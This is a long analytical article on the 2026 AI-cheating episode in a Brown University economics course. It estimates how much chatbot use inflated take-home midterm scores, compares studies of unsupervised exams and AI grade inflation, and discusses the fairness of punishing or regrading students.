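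Kuo's observation is more useful because the content of her exams stayed about the same. But the article gives no figures, and the shooting happened that same year, so AI wasn't the only thing that had changed. Better evidence comes from elsewhere, such as the study of Chinese schoolchildren summarized by The Decoder, in which homework scores rose and exam scores fell. It makes lost learning at Brown more believable but doesn't show how much there was in this class.

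The syllabus may have made the problem worse, because students who expected to take both exams at home had less reason to practice solving problems quickly and from memory. They knew by April that the final would be in person, but the remaining weeks were not much time to learn most of a course in mathematical economics.

### Was the final itself harder?

The three-hour limit must have lowered some students' marks, and it helps to explain why the class did worse in May than on the March midterm, when students had practically unlimited time. But earlier classes also took their exams in person and against the clock, and they never averaged below 65, so the limit doesn't explain the record low unless those classes had more time.

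The final may also have been harder than the midterm, since finals usually include material from the second half of a course and often from all of it. No report describes the content of Serrano's final. But if it was cumulative every year, that can't explain why the 2026 average was so much lower than in other years.

Serrano could have written a harder final than usual, or the graders could have marked it more strictly after what they saw on the midterm. There is no evidence of either, but marking proofs involves judgment, especially about how much credit to give an incomplete one. Comparing the 2026 final with earlier ones would help settle the matter, but Serrano hasn't published it.

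The stakes were also higher, since the class knew that the final might count for more than planned. Higher stakes make some students anxious and others study harder, so they could have lowered or raised the average.

Some students gave up, but the three zeros lowered the average by less than three points. Others may have written a few lines and left, which would have earned them low marks rather than zeros, but no report includes a count of them.

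The shooting probably also affected some students' performance on the final. Serrano told Pascual that many students still felt anxious on campus, and they had to sit in a classroom for three hours to take the exam.

The distress is well documented, but its effect on the marks is conjecture, and it is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. The 59 students would have needed about 970 more points in total to average 65. If distress had affected a quarter of them, each of those students would have had to lose about 65 points to account for the whole gap. A smaller loss spread across many students is more plausible, but then marks on other in-person exams at Brown that spring should also have been lower, and nobody has published a comparison.

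### Which baseline is closer to the truth?

How much AI raised the midterm marks depends on when the causes of the low final exam scores began. If the class was weaker than usual, it was already weaker on March 5, and its midterm average without AI would have been lower than in past years. Anything students had failed to learn by then would also have lowered that average. But time pressure in May, or a decision to hand in a blank final, would not have affected what students could do at home in March.

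Let s be the share of the final's shortfall that already existed in March. Leaving aside differences between the exams themselves, the inflation was:

(96 − M) + s × (M − 48.6)

With M at 72.5, this gives 23.5 points if none of the shortfall existed in March, about 35 if half of it did, and 47.4 if all of it did. The two baselines are therefore the two ends of one range. A weaker class would have needed more forbidden help to average 96, because weak students would also have done badly on an honest midterm. The weakness of the class is therefore not a reason to think the chart exaggerates the cheating, even if weak students were always going to do badly on the final.

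The midterm itself also differed from earlier ones. Serrano made the questions harder, which would have lowered an honest class's scores and made a comparison with past midterms underestimate the inflation. But students also had far more time, which would have had the opposite effect. The two effects roughly cancel if he judged the extra difficulty well, but he had no earlier take-home results in this course to judge by.

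The final has problems as a baseline too. The 47-point estimate would be too high if the final was harder than the midterm, or if time pressure or students giving up lowered the final scores. It could also be too low, because students had about two more months to study and those who knew they had cheated on the midterm had a strong reason to catch up. The final average also leaves out the 27 students who never took it. They seem likely to have done worse than the rest, given how many of them left with perfect midterm scores. If so, marks were inflated more across the whole class than among the 59 students who took the final.

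The number of admissions allows a rough check. If only the 53 students who reportedly admitted using AI had inflated marks, they must have gained about 38 points each to raise the average of all 86 students by 23.5 points. That is believable, since it would lift someone from around 60 to nearly 100. Raising the average by 47.4 points would have required gains of about 77 points each. Even if all 53 scored 100, they would have averaged only about 23 without AI.

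Such a low average is possible in a class where 19 people failed the final, but it is more likely that honest students also did worse in May than in March. If so, using the final as a baseline wrongly counts their drop in marks as inflation. The alternative is that more than 53 students had forbidden help.

A reasonable guess is that AI raised the midterm marks by about 25 to 40 points on average. The increase would be near 25 points if the class was only slightly weaker than usual and the extra time alone raised its marks a lot. It would be near 40 if the class was much weaker, or had already learned very little by March. The published figures don't allow a much narrower estimate.

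### Regression to the mean

People who get an extreme result on one test tend to get a less extreme one on the next, an effect called regression to the mean. It happens because exam marks depend on luck as well as knowledge. The highest scorers include more than their share of people who were lucky that day, perhaps because the questions covered what they had revised. They are unlikely to be equally lucky next time.

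*The Comeback Kids*, a statistics lesson from Colorado State University, demonstrates this with simulated exams. Each student has a fixed ability, drawn from a distribution with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely values are spread around their average) of 10. Each exam mark is the student's ability plus random luck, which has an average of zero and the same standard deviation of 10. Luck on the final is independent of luck on the midterm.

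Luck and ability vary equally in this simulation, so about half of any student's distance from the average is luck. Each extra point on the midterm should therefore go with about half a point on the final, and in the simulated data it went with 0.463 points. Without learning or forgetting anything, students who scored 70 on the midterm, 20 points above average, would score about 59 on the final on average (50 + 0.463 × 20), and those who scored 30 would score about 41.

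The simulated class's average stays at about 50 because good and bad luck roughly cancel out across students. Regression to the mean changes where individual students score relative to the average, but not the average itself, so it can't by itself explain why the average in Serrano's class fell from 96 to 48.6.

Regression to the mean can't explain much of what happened to the students with perfect midterm scores either. A student who scored 100 on the midterm was only four points above the class average. If the final had been a similar exam with a similar average, regression to the mean would have lowered that student's score by at most about four points.

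Regression to the mean may have played a larger part in the result of S22, the only student on the chart who did better on the final. S22 scored 55 on the midterm, about 40 points below the class average, and someone that far below it has probably had some bad luck. We would therefore expect S22 to finish closer to the average on the final, but S22 finished ten points above it. The likelier explanation is that S22 took the midterm honestly and was being compared with inflated marks.

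Regression to the mean can't explain a class's fall from far above its usual average to far below it. Serrano's course attracted attention because its midterm average was extreme compared with those of earlier years, and if that was partly luck, the next average would probably be closer to normal. But luck has little effect on the average of 86 people, and a return to normal would have meant an average somewhere above 65 on the final.

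### The ceiling at 100

The maximum score on the midterm was 100, and 40 of the 86 students got it. The exam therefore couldn't distinguish between those 40, a limitation known as a ceiling effect. One of them may have only just solved the last problem, while another could have solved much harder ones.

The 100-point ceiling also limits how much a student can gain by cheating. Someone who could earn 95 honestly can gain at most 5 points, while someone who could earn 40 can gain 60. Cheating can therefore help the weakest students most, and it moves everyone toward the same mark. An average inflation of 30 points could include a strong student who used AI on every question and gained almost nothing.

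Individual score gaps are hard to interpret because nearly all the midterm scores on the chart were within 15 points of each other, while the final scores were spread far more widely. A student's gap therefore depends almost entirely on the final score. Someone who scored 30 on the final has a gap of about 65 points, whether the cause was using a chatbot on the midterm in March or having a panic attack during the final in May.

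### How to measure inflation properly

The most direct method is to assign students to an exam format at random. Serrano could have given all 86 students the same midterm on the same day, with the same three-hour limit, but had 43 take it at home and 43 in a supervised room. Random assignment would make the groups about equally able, and both would have had the same lectures and homework. The difference between their averages would then be a good estimate of how much working unsupervised raised the marks.

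A class of 86 would be large enough to tell an inflation of 16 points from one of 31 or 47. If marks have a standard deviation of 20 on the supervised exam and 8 on the take-home, where most are close to 100, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction.

Randomly assigning students to take the exam at home or in person would be unfair if the marks counted equally, since only the students at home could cheat. Serrano could have avoided this by grading the two groups separately or by not counting the exam. But students would have less reason to cheat on an exam that didn't count, so the experiment would probably show less inflation than a real exam. A more serious objection in spring 2026 was that he would have been sending randomly chosen students back into a classroom that some of them were afraid to enter.

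In another design, every student works in both settings, using two sets of questions of similar difficulty. Half the class answers set A at home and set B under supervision, and the other half does the reverse, because no two sets are exactly equally hard.

Suppose that set A is 10 points easier than set B, and that working at home adds 30 points. Students who take set A at home average 90 there and 50 in person, a gap of 40 points. Those who take set B at home average 80 there and 60 in person, a gap of 20. The average of the two gaps is 30, which is the true effect, and calculating it doesn't require knowing which set is easier. Serrano's students all took the same exam at home and a different one in person, so the difference in difficulty can't be removed from their results.

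A short retest would have been the easiest method. A few days after the midterm, Serrano could have given the students half an hour in person to prove one of the midterm statements again, or a slightly altered version. Students who had worked out the proof themselves should have been able to reconstruct most of it. They would have had little time to forget the material and no new material to learn.

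A retest could understate the inflation, because students might memorize the chatbot's proof beforehand. Changing the question would make that harder. Some honest students would also do badly because of nerves, so a poor result would be stronger evidence about the class than about any one student. Anyone still unwilling to sit in a classroom could explain the proof to Serrano in his office.

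## What do larger studies of supervised and unsupervised work find?

Students tend to score higher when nobody supervises them, and did long before ChatGPT. In the older studies, though, students who did well under supervision usually did well without it too. That correlation had almost disappeared in Serrano's class, and recent research on homework suggests that AI is weakening it elsewhere.

### Online exams in 2020

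In March 2020 the pandemic closed American campuses halfway through a semester, so many students took supervised exams in the first half of a course and unsupervised online exams in the second. *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) compared the two sets of scores for 1,998 students in 18 courses at a large public university in the Midwest. The courses ranged from microbiology to Asian art and included one in intermediate microeconomics.

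Chan and Ahn averaged each student's in-person and online scores separately, calculated the correlation between the two within each course, and pooled the results. The correlation was 0.59 overall and positive in all 18 courses. For nine courses, they also had scores from semesters with only in-person exams, and scores from the first and second halves of those semesters correlated at 0.74. Since even in-person exam scores don't correlate perfectly with each other, 0.74 is roughly the highest correlation that could be expected between online and in-person scores.

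Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for, which is 35 percent for 0.59 and 55 percent for 0.74. The online exams were still informative, but apparently less so. When Chan and Ahn compared only the same nine courses, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.74, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Chan and Ahn also looked for signs of cheating. Weak students have the most reason to cheat, so if cheating worked, students with poor in-person scores should have done surprisingly well online. On a graph, the line relating the two scores would flatten at the lower end. They found no such flattening and concluded that cheating was either uncommon or ineffective.

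This test can miss a lot of cheating. If every student cheated and recovered half the marks they would otherwise have lost, someone who deserved 50 would get 75, and someone who deserved 80 would get 90. The weaker student would gain more, but plotting actual scores against deserved scores would still give an exact straight line. Chan and Ahn acknowledged that their data would also fit nearly everyone having cheated.

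### Newton's objection

Newton (2023), in *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating*, pointed to a result in their supplementary material. Average scores had risen when the exams moved online, by g = 0.4 overall and 0.7 on multiple-choice questions. The statistic g (Hedges' g) expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = (online average − in-person average) ÷ standard deviation

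The full formula also corrects slightly for small samples. If marks have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, a g of 0.4 is a rise of 5 points. Newton thought cheating was the simplest explanation, since many students admit to it in surveys and it is easier without supervision.

Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Reply to Newton*, put the rise at about 5 percent and offered other causes. Five courses had dropped open-ended questions or used many more multiple-choice ones, two had officially allowed notes, and eight had given students a longer window, from 12 hours to a week. They also argued that an instructor can correct a general rise by setting a harder exam or moving the grade cutoffs, so they cared more about whether the exams ranked students in a similar order.

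The two sides were measuring different things. Four invented students show how an average and a correlation can move separately:

| Exam | Scores of the four students | Average | Correlation with in-person scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 65 | – |
| Online, everyone gains 20 | 70, 80, 90, 100 | 85 | 1 |
| Online, same marks in a different order | 60, 80, 50, 70 | 65 | 0 |

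If everyone gains 20 points, the marks are badly inflated, but the best student still has the highest mark. An exam becomes useless for telling students apart if their marks are swapped among them, even though the average looks normal. Newton was right that a strong correlation doesn't show that students were honest, and Chan and Ahn were right that inflated marks can still be informative.

They also wrote in their reply that they would worry about inflation so severe that nearly all students scored at a similarly high level, such as 90 percent. The results of Serrano's midterm fit that description reasonably well.

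### The same test at Brown

For *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, Topaz and Bahl (2026) downloaded the scores behind Whitford's chart. Of the 59 midterm scores, 54 were above 90. The correlation between midterm and final scores was 0.06, and it was only 0.09 among the 36 students who scored below 100 on the midterm.

Topaz and Bahl checked whether the ceiling at 100 and other innocent causes could explain the result. As in the Colorado State lesson, they simulated students with a fixed ability and some luck on each exam. These students also gained 20 points by working at home and lost 18 on a harder, more stressful final. They capped scores at 100 and removed 27 of the strongest students or highest scorers from each class. The correlation still averaged 0.59 across 2,000 simulated classes, and no class had one as low as 0.06.

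These simulations assume that both exams measured the same knowledge fairly reliably. The scores can't rule out that the link between the two exams' results disappeared because the final tested largely different skills. But 53 students reportedly admitted to using AI, so the more likely explanation is that many midterm answers weren't the students' own work.

The downloaded data also conflict with press counts of perfect midterm scores. The data show 23 perfect scores among the 59 students, but the press reported 40 in the whole class, including 22 among those who left, which implies only 18 among the 59. At least one of these counts is therefore wrong. If 17 of the 27 absent students had perfect scores instead of 22, chance alone would produce such an imbalance about once in 30 classes rather than once in 90,000, and the departures would be much weaker evidence of cheating.

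Topaz and Bahl also summarize two other studies from before ChatGPT. Steger and colleagues (2020) pooled 49 studies of ability tests with more than 100,000 test takers. Unsupervised scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher on average, and the correlation between supervised and unsupervised scores was 0.58 when the same people took tests both ways. Dendir and Maxwell (2020) studied 648 students in two online courses that introduced webcam supervision. Average scores with the cameras on were 18.6 points lower in economics and 13.5 points lower in geography. The students with and without cameras were different groups, and being recorded may have made some students nervous.

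### Grades in Texas

The largest recent study is *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026), a working paper from the University of California, Berkeley. It analyzes about 507,000 grades from 319 courses at a selective public university in Texas, covering every fall semester from 2018 to 2025.

Chirikov measured how much of each course AI could do, because he didn't know which students had used it. His measure was the share of required tasks that involved writing or coding, which he took from the fall 2022 syllabuses. The university had published these before ChatGPT appeared, so instructors couldn't have changed their courses in response to it.

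He then used a method called difference-in-differences. If grades in two kinds of course move in parallel for years and then separate after ChatGPT's release, the change in the gap between them is the estimated effect. Before 2023, the grades did not diverge significantly. Afterward, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in courses with greater exposure to AI.

The 13-point effect is for a course made up entirely of writing and coding, compared with one that has neither. The average course had an exposure of 24 percent, which implies an effect of about 3 points (0.24 × 13). The share of A grades across all the courses rose from 44.0 percent in 2022 to 47.8 percent in 2025.

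The result more relevant to Brown is that exposure to AI had almost no effect on the share of A grades in courses where unsupervised work, including take-home exams, made up no more than about 30 percent of the grade. The effect was 16 percentage points larger in courses with more unsupervised work. If AI had simply helped students learn, or if better students had moved into the exposed courses, grades should have risen in both groups of courses.

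This is a reasonable but indirect causal case that AI inflated grades. More generous marking of essays after 2022 could have produced a similar pattern. As a check, Chirikov repeated the analysis with oral presentations, where AI is less help, and found no significant effect. But that estimate had a margin of error of about 18 points, so it couldn't rule out an effect of 13 points. Coding made up only about 1 percent of tasks, so the findings are almost entirely about writing and may not apply to a course built on mathematical proofs.

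*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, by Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, found something similar at an Israeli university. The study compared courses that were more and less compatible with AI, before and after ChatGPT's release. Grades rose in the more compatible courses, especially among weaker students. Students' grades also became more alike in those courses.

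### Homework and exams in China

The study of Chinese schoolchildren that The Decoder summarized, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), is closer to what may have happened in ECON 1170 because it covers both unsupervised work and supervised exams. It uses up to 30 months of records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The records include homework scores, the time each assignment took, and results from monthly closed-book exams.

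The researchers identified AI users through a June 2025 survey that asked students when they had first used AI. Teachers told students to check the registration dates in their AI apps. By then, about 80 percent had started using AI. The researchers compared how these students' scores changed after they started with the change over the same period among students who never did.

Six to ten months after students began using AI, their homework scores were 18 percent higher and their exam scores 20 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Both percentages are relative to the average score of students not using AI. The average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45.

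The evidence for cause and effect is stronger here than in Texas. Before they started using AI, the users had almost the same scores as students who never used it. Heavier users also had larger losses, from 5 percent among students who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30 percent among those who used it for five hours or more.

But students chose when to start using AI, and a teenager who was losing interest in school might have turned to it for that reason. Strömberg and colleagues reply that exam scores almost never fell this far without AI. Only five students who weren't using it saw their scores drop by more than 20 percent over six months. That is a good answer, but the size of the effect, 1.4 standard deviations, is still a reason for some caution. It is this large partly because averaging several subjects makes the spread of scores smaller. In mathematics alone the effect was 0.84,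 still more than twice the 0.4 that Newton called large.

The exam losses took about six months to build up, whereas Serrano's midterm and final were about two months apart. If his students lost learning in a similar way, much of the loss probably came before the midterm, in that course or earlier ones. That would support the higher estimates of how much AI inflated their midterm marks. This is only suggestive, though, because Chinese schools are very different from an advanced economics course.

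### Does homework still predict exam results?

Among the Chinese students who didn't use AI, those with higher homework scores tended to do better on exams. But among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores went with lower exam scores.

Mathematics researchers have started to track the correlation between homework and exam scores separately from the gap in averages. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, a 2025 paper, measures both the difference between a student's homework and exam scores and the correlation between the two across a class. It uses the term "correlation collapse" for a weakening of that correlation.

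*Argus* (2026) scores homework for signs that a language model wrote it. Students whose homework showed the fewest signs averaged 73.6 percent on exams. The average fell steadily as the signs increased, to 42.5 percent in the group with the most. In spring 2020, before ChatGPT, the same score was weakly positively correlated with exam results, so the tool doesn't seem merely to pick out weak students' homework. But the 31-point difference is based on students from several years, whose exams may not have been equally hard, and students who were already struggling may have used AI more.

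Strömberg and colleagues found that AI users who spent as long on homework as other students got similar exam scores. But about 81 percent of established users finished their homework faster, in a way that suggested AI was doing the work.

*Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* describes an experiment in a graduate course on time series, where two groups of students could each use AI on one of their two midterms. Access to AI was associated with higher scores only when students were adequately prepared. This seems to conflict with the Israeli finding that weaker students gained most. The type of task may explain the difference, since someone with hours to work at home can try many more prompts than someone in the middle of an exam.

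The evidence from Brown itself is only anecdotal. Pakzad-Hurson described strong homework and poor tests, and exam scores fell in Kuo's course, both of which match the Chinese pattern. Kuo also told The Brown Daily Herald about odd homework solutions that used terms she hadn't taught. She grades homework on effort, so her students had little need to get the answers right. Both economists spoke after Serrano's suspicions had become known, which may have influenced their impressions.

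### How many students admit to cheating?

Researchers from Berkeley, the University of Technology Sydney and Cornell surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities in spring 2024. Chirikov, one of the researchers, told Maya L. Kapoor of Berkeley in an interview that at least 9 percent of students who used AI reported using it to cheat. The share was 26 percent among daily users and 7 percent among monthly users. About two-thirds of respondents used AI, so roughly 6 percent of everyone surveyed reported cheating with it.

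Chirikov called the numbers conservative and said the survey already felt like it came "from a past life." Students use AI much more now. In October 2025, 57 percent of American college students said they used it for coursework at least weekly, and about one in five said daily, The EDU Ledger reported.

Surveys at individual universities give higher figures, but they ask about different things:

- At Princeton, 36 percent of the Class of 2022 reported violating the Honor Code at some point in four years, according to The Daily Princetonian. They graduated before ChatGPT came out.
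- In 2025, nearly 30 percent of more than 500 Princeton seniors said they had cheated on an assignment or exam while at the university, as Entrepreneur's *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years* reported.
- The same 2025 survey asked about using a language model on an assignment when it was not allowed. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *What’s Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?* gives the result as 25 percent of arts and science students and 37 percent of engineers.
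- In 2026, 24.8 percent of Princeton seniors said they had cheated on an assignment or exam in violation of the Honor Code, according to The Daily Princetonian.
- At Harvard, 47 percent of 850 seniors said in a 2024 student newspaper survey that they had cheated, as Fortune (2026) reported. The figure isn't specific to AI.

In the Princeton figures, cheating seems to fall just as AI made it easier. The wording may partly explain this, since "violating the Honor Code" covers more than cheating on one's own work. Some students may also not consider forbidden AI use cheating. In 2025, about as many seniors admitted to using AI against the rules as admitted to cheating of any kind, which would be surprising unless nearly all the cheaters had used AI.

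Even anonymous surveys probably miss some cheating, because respondents want to look good. Researchers at the University of Chicago told The Hechinger Report that students are ashamed of using AI and don't want their peers to think them dishonest or incapable. Others may fear that someone will trace their answers back to them, or may not know that they broke the rules.

Survey results also depend on the question asked. In a British survey of more than 6,000 students, 5.2 percent of habitual users admitted to using AI always or most of the time when they knew it was forbidden, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). But only 67 percent of AI users said they wouldn't use it on an assessment if told not to.

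Indirect questions, like those in the 2024 American survey, can make it easier for people to answer honestly. In a common version called the list experiment, half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half do the same with those four plus "I have used AI to cheat." If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.1, about 10 percent have cheated, but nobody can tell which ones.

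In Serrano's class, 53 of the 86 students (62 percent) admitted cheating, a higher share than in any of these surveys. Their answers concerned a single exam, and they faced no penalty from him. They had also chosen a course with take-home exams, so their answers are weak evidence of how common cheating is at Brown as a whole.

### Brown's gap beside the other results

The main effects use four different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly:

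| Source | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and Ahn | Same students, online and in-person exams | About 5 percent higher online (g = 0.4) |
| Dendir and Maxwell | Different groups, with and without webcam supervision | 18.6 points higher without it in economics |
| Chirikov | Courses with full and no exposure to AI | 13 percentage points more A grades |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Students before and after starting to use AI | Homework up 18 percent, exams down 20 percent |
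| Serrano's class | Take-home midterm and in-person final | 47.4 points lower on the final |

The Texas result can't be converted into exam points, because the number of A grades depends on where instructors set the cutoff. The other results allow rough comparisons.

For the 59 students, Topaz and Bahl put the average fall from midterm to final at 46.9 points. The falls had a standard deviation of 22.8, which implies a typical standard deviation of about 16 points on a single exam, because midterm and final scores were almost unrelated. Dividing 46.9 by 16 gives a g of about 2.9, roughly seven times Chan and Ahn's. It is this large partly because the midterm scores were tightly bunched, which makes the standard deviation small.

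Dendir and Maxwell found that students scored 18.6 points higher on unsupervised exams than other groups did on supervised ones. That figure is better compared with the 16 to 31 points by which the midterm average at Brown exceeded the usual midterm averages than with the full 47.4-point gap. On that comparison, Serrano's take-home result is high but not far outside what researchers had seen before ChatGPT.

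The Brown results most closely match those from China. Serrano's midterm average was 20 to 48 percent above its usual level, and the average on the final was at least 25 percent below any earlier one. In China, homework scores rose by 18 percent and exam scores fell by 20 percent. But Strömberg and colleagues followed the same students over time, while the Brown percentages come from comparing the 2026 class with earlier and probably stronger ones.

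## Could the scores be used against individual students?

The scores alone couldn't fairly be used to punish individual students. They show that the midterm failed as a test, and with the graders' findings they show that cheating was widespread, but we can't tell from a large score gap whether a particular student cheated. Serrano could throw out the exam for everyone, as he did, but punishing a student for cheating would have required evidence about that student.

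### From most of the class to one student

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described this problem in 1977 with an imaginary rodeo. There are 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 of them paid. If the organizers sue one spectator at random, there is a 50.1 percent chance that this person didn't pay. That meets the usual standard in civil cases, which is "more likely than not", yet most people think the spectator shouldn't lose. The same argument would work against any of the 499 who paid.

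If 53 of the 86 students in Serrano's class used AI, a student we know nothing else about has a 62 percent chance of having used it. If that were enough to convict one student, it would be enough to convict all 86, including the one who scored about 95 on both exams.

A score gap is better evidence than mere membership of the class, because it at least concerns the student's own work. But it has the same weakness. Here is an invented class of 100 students, 60 of whom cheated on a take-home exam:

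| | Gap above 40 points | Gap of 40 points or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Honest | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Of the five honest students with large gaps, two were ill during the final, and three panicked and handed in blank papers. A rule that punished everyone with a gap above 40 points would be right nine times out of ten, but it would punish these five and miss 15 students who cheated.

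A higher cut-off wouldn't necessarily help. If the three students with blank papers had done very well at home, they would have some of the largest gaps in the class, so even a very high cut-off would flag them. In Serrano's real class, the three students with zeros have the largest gaps.

The 90 percent in the example also depends on how often honest students' scores fall by more than 40 points. Nobody knows that rate for ECON 1170, where the final was in a different format and even strong students lost marks.

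### Why detection software doesn't help

AI-detection software gives a probability that a chatbot wrote a piece of text. Using that probability as evidence against individual students also requires a cut-off, and some honest students will score above it.

Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) found that AI detectors often flag human writing, miss AI writing, and are biased against people whose first language isn't English. They also can't tell whether a chatbot fixed someone's grammar or wrote the whole answer. Of the 13 peer institutions the committee reviewed, seven discouraged or declined to endorse detectors, and none endorsed them. The committee wants Brown to teach its staff why an academic code case shouldn't rest entirely on a detector.

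AI detectors are probably especially unsuited to mathematical proofs. A student can rewrite a chatbot's proof in different words, which leaves the software little to find even though the argument is still the chatbot's. Serrano's graders did better by comparing the arguments.

### How Brown handles an accusation

The Brown Daily Herald's *Guilty or not guilty* (2025) describes the university's procedure. Love Wallace, the associate dean responsible for the academic code, reviews every allegation and first decides whether the behavior would break the code if the allegation were true. Wallace then informs the student and offers a meeting to hear their side, after which Wallace can withdraw the allegation.

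A student with no earlier violations can accept responsibility without going before the Standing Committee on the Academic Code. The professor then chooses the penalty, from a warning to no credit for the course. In other cases that go forward, the committee decides whether it is more likely than not that a violation occurred. Penalties in those cases range from a reprimand to expulsion, according to Brown University's *Academic Code*.

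When the committee suspects AI use, it looks for evidence about the individual student, mainly by examining how the student produced the work. This might mean looking at drafts of an essay or the rough working for a proof, or asking the student to explain the proof's argument.

Direct evidence makes it much easier to act against individual students, as an earlier case in the same department shows. In spring 2023, Alex Poterack, who teaches economics at Brown, saw students in intermediate microeconomics looking at each other's papers and talking during the final. He filmed them on his phone, then emailed the class to say that anyone who confessed would get no credit for the course but face no further penalty, and that he would report the rest. Many students confessed, including some he hadn't caught. He reported the students on the video who did not confess.

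Serrano's best evidence about individuals was in the exam papers, such as the identical papers from study partners and the answers that shared ChatGPT's odd proof. He had nothing as direct as a video. The later confessions are also evidence, but he obtained them by promising not to penalize the students. Using them in formal cases would leave students who told the truth worse off than those who said nothing.

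### Regrading without a verdict

By voiding the midterm, Serrano avoided having to prove that any particular student broke the rules, as he would have had to do to punish one. He only had to show that the exam's marks didn't measure what students could do, and the class results were good evidence of that.

The final now counted for 80 percent of the course grade, and the pass mark had dropped from 50 to 40. Nineteen students failed, though no one had ruled that any of them cheated. Aftermath gives the scores of a few students from the chart, including S41, whose score fell from 94.5 to 37. S41 was 19th from the bottom, so was apparently the highest-ranked student who failed.

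The effect on each grade is easy to estimate. The final was originally supposed to count for half, so its extra 30 percentage points presumably came from the midterm. If so, the regrading changed a student's course total by:

0.3 × (final score − midterm score)

Each student therefore lost 0.3 points for every point of their score gap. S41, with a gap of 57.5 points, lost about 17 points, while S22 gained about one. The average loss was about 14 points. Lowering the pass mark by 10 points offset much of that loss, but only for students near the mark. Some of the roughly 18 students who scored between 40 and 59 on the final may have passed because of this change.

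Serrano accused no individual student, but the regrading in effect penalised students in proportion to the gap between their take-home and in-person scores. Unlike a rule that punished everyone above a cut-off, it left no finding of dishonesty against a student who had just had a bad day.

Failing the course also has milder consequences at Brown than elsewhere. Serrano (2022), in *Brown's grading system and advising culture are suppressing student achievement*, complained that the university's lowest grade, "no credit," doesn't appear on official transcripts. If that was still the rule in 2026, an employer reading the official transcript of one of the 19 wouldn't see the failure.

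### Was it fair to honest students?

The regrading was fairer than keeping the midterm, though some honest students probably lost marks they had earned. In an invented example, one student worked honestly, scored 90 at home with plenty of time, and got 70 on the final. Another used AI to get 95 at home but had also learned the material, and got 90 on the final. The honest student would lose 6 points from the regrading, and the cheater 1.5.

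Relying so heavily on one exam also makes luck more important. A student who scored 20 points below their usual level on the final would have lost 10 points from the course total under the original plan and 16 under the new one. A supervised replacement midterm in April would have reduced this risk and given honest students a second chance to show what they knew.

The switch to an in-person final was hardest on students who had chosen the course because they were afraid to sit in a classroom after the shooting. But Serrano gave students enough notice of the switch, and of the condition for voiding the midterm, to prepare or drop the course.

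Keeping the midterm would have been worse for most honest students. An honest student who scored 60 would have been 37 points behind a classmate who used a chatbot to get 97. With the midterm weighted at 30 percent, that is a difference of about 11 points in the course total. The gap matters especially where professors grade on a curve. Irene Zheng, a Brown student, told The Brown Daily Herald that many economics classes give an A to 30 or 40 percent of students. In such a class, every A that a student gets by cheating can lower someone else's grade. Nobody has reported whether ECON 1170 used a curve.

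### What Serrano and Brown say about each other

Serrano told Whitford that administrators' response to the cheating had been "meek." According to Gioino, he sent his evidence to the dean of the college and the provost, and neither responded at first. After he took the case to the academic code committee, he received a note calling it "a wake-up call." He said the provost had still not replied by late June.

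In Whitford's slightly different account, which Why Evolution Is True quotes, Serrano sent his data to the committee in May and got no response. After he went public in late June, the committee asked him, through his department chair, to file a separate complaint against each student he suspected, with a copy of the student's exam. The two versions are compatible if Serrano didn't regard a short note as a response to his complaint.

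Serrano repeated his criticism of the administration in an op-ed for The Free Press on July 12, as Fox News' *Ivy League professor rips university for lackluster response to alleged mass AI* (2026) reported. But he had his dean's approval when he moved the final into a classroom in the spring, according to Inside Higher Ed.

Brown responded that it has a procedure and Serrano hadn't used it. Its spokesman, Brian Clark, told Gioino that the elected, faculty-led committee investigates reported violations and decides on any penalty. He told Whitford that the procedure is the same for one student or several. Clark also said that several academic leaders had been in touch with Serrano to explain it, but that Serrano had not supplied the necessary details. Clark's statement gives no dates, so it is unclear whether anyone explained the procedure to Serrano in May.

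Brown was right to ask for individual complaints. A student facing suspension or expulsion should be able to see the evidence against them and answer it, and a chart of 59 anonymous students doesn't allow that. If Serrano's account is accurate, though, the committee could have made the same request in May instead of waiting until the story was in the newspapers.

The procedure is also badly suited to cheating on this scale. In a normal year, 100 to 145 students go through the academic code process. Complaints against 53 more, all from one course, would have increased the caseload by between a third and a half, and Serrano would have had to prepare each complaint.

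In mid-July, Svrluga wrote that Brown was looking into what had happened. According to The Korea Daily, the university never opened a formal investigation. As of early December 2026, Brown had published no outcome, and no report says whether Serrano filed the individual complaints.

### Brown's report on AI

Brown's provost, Francis J. Doyle III, set up the university's AI committee in March 2025, and it delivered its full draft report in February 2026, before Serrano's students took the midterm. The committee later revised the draft, and Brown published the report on July 7, the day before Whitford's article appeared. One of the committee's ten principles is to "de-emphasize punishment." The blogger at Why Evolution Is True took this as a sign that Brown was going easier on cheaters after the scandal, but the committee's work didn't begin as a response to Serrano's case.

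The report also does not excuse what happened in ECON 1170. It recommends that Brown start from what students already accept about help from other people. For example, having a classmate quiz you is fine, but paying a service to solve a take-home exam problem is "completely unacceptable." It also recommends that the university update its academic codes for AI and enforce clear limits on misuse.

The committee used a locally run language model to help analyze almost 3,000 syllabi from the two academic years before Serrano's course. Only a quarter of courses in 2023–24 and a third in 2024–25 had any discussion of an AI policy. In an interview published by Brown University (2026) on August 20, Michael Littman, the associate provost for AI, said that more than half of the syllabi did not mention AI and that it was very difficult to hold students to a standard nobody had stated.

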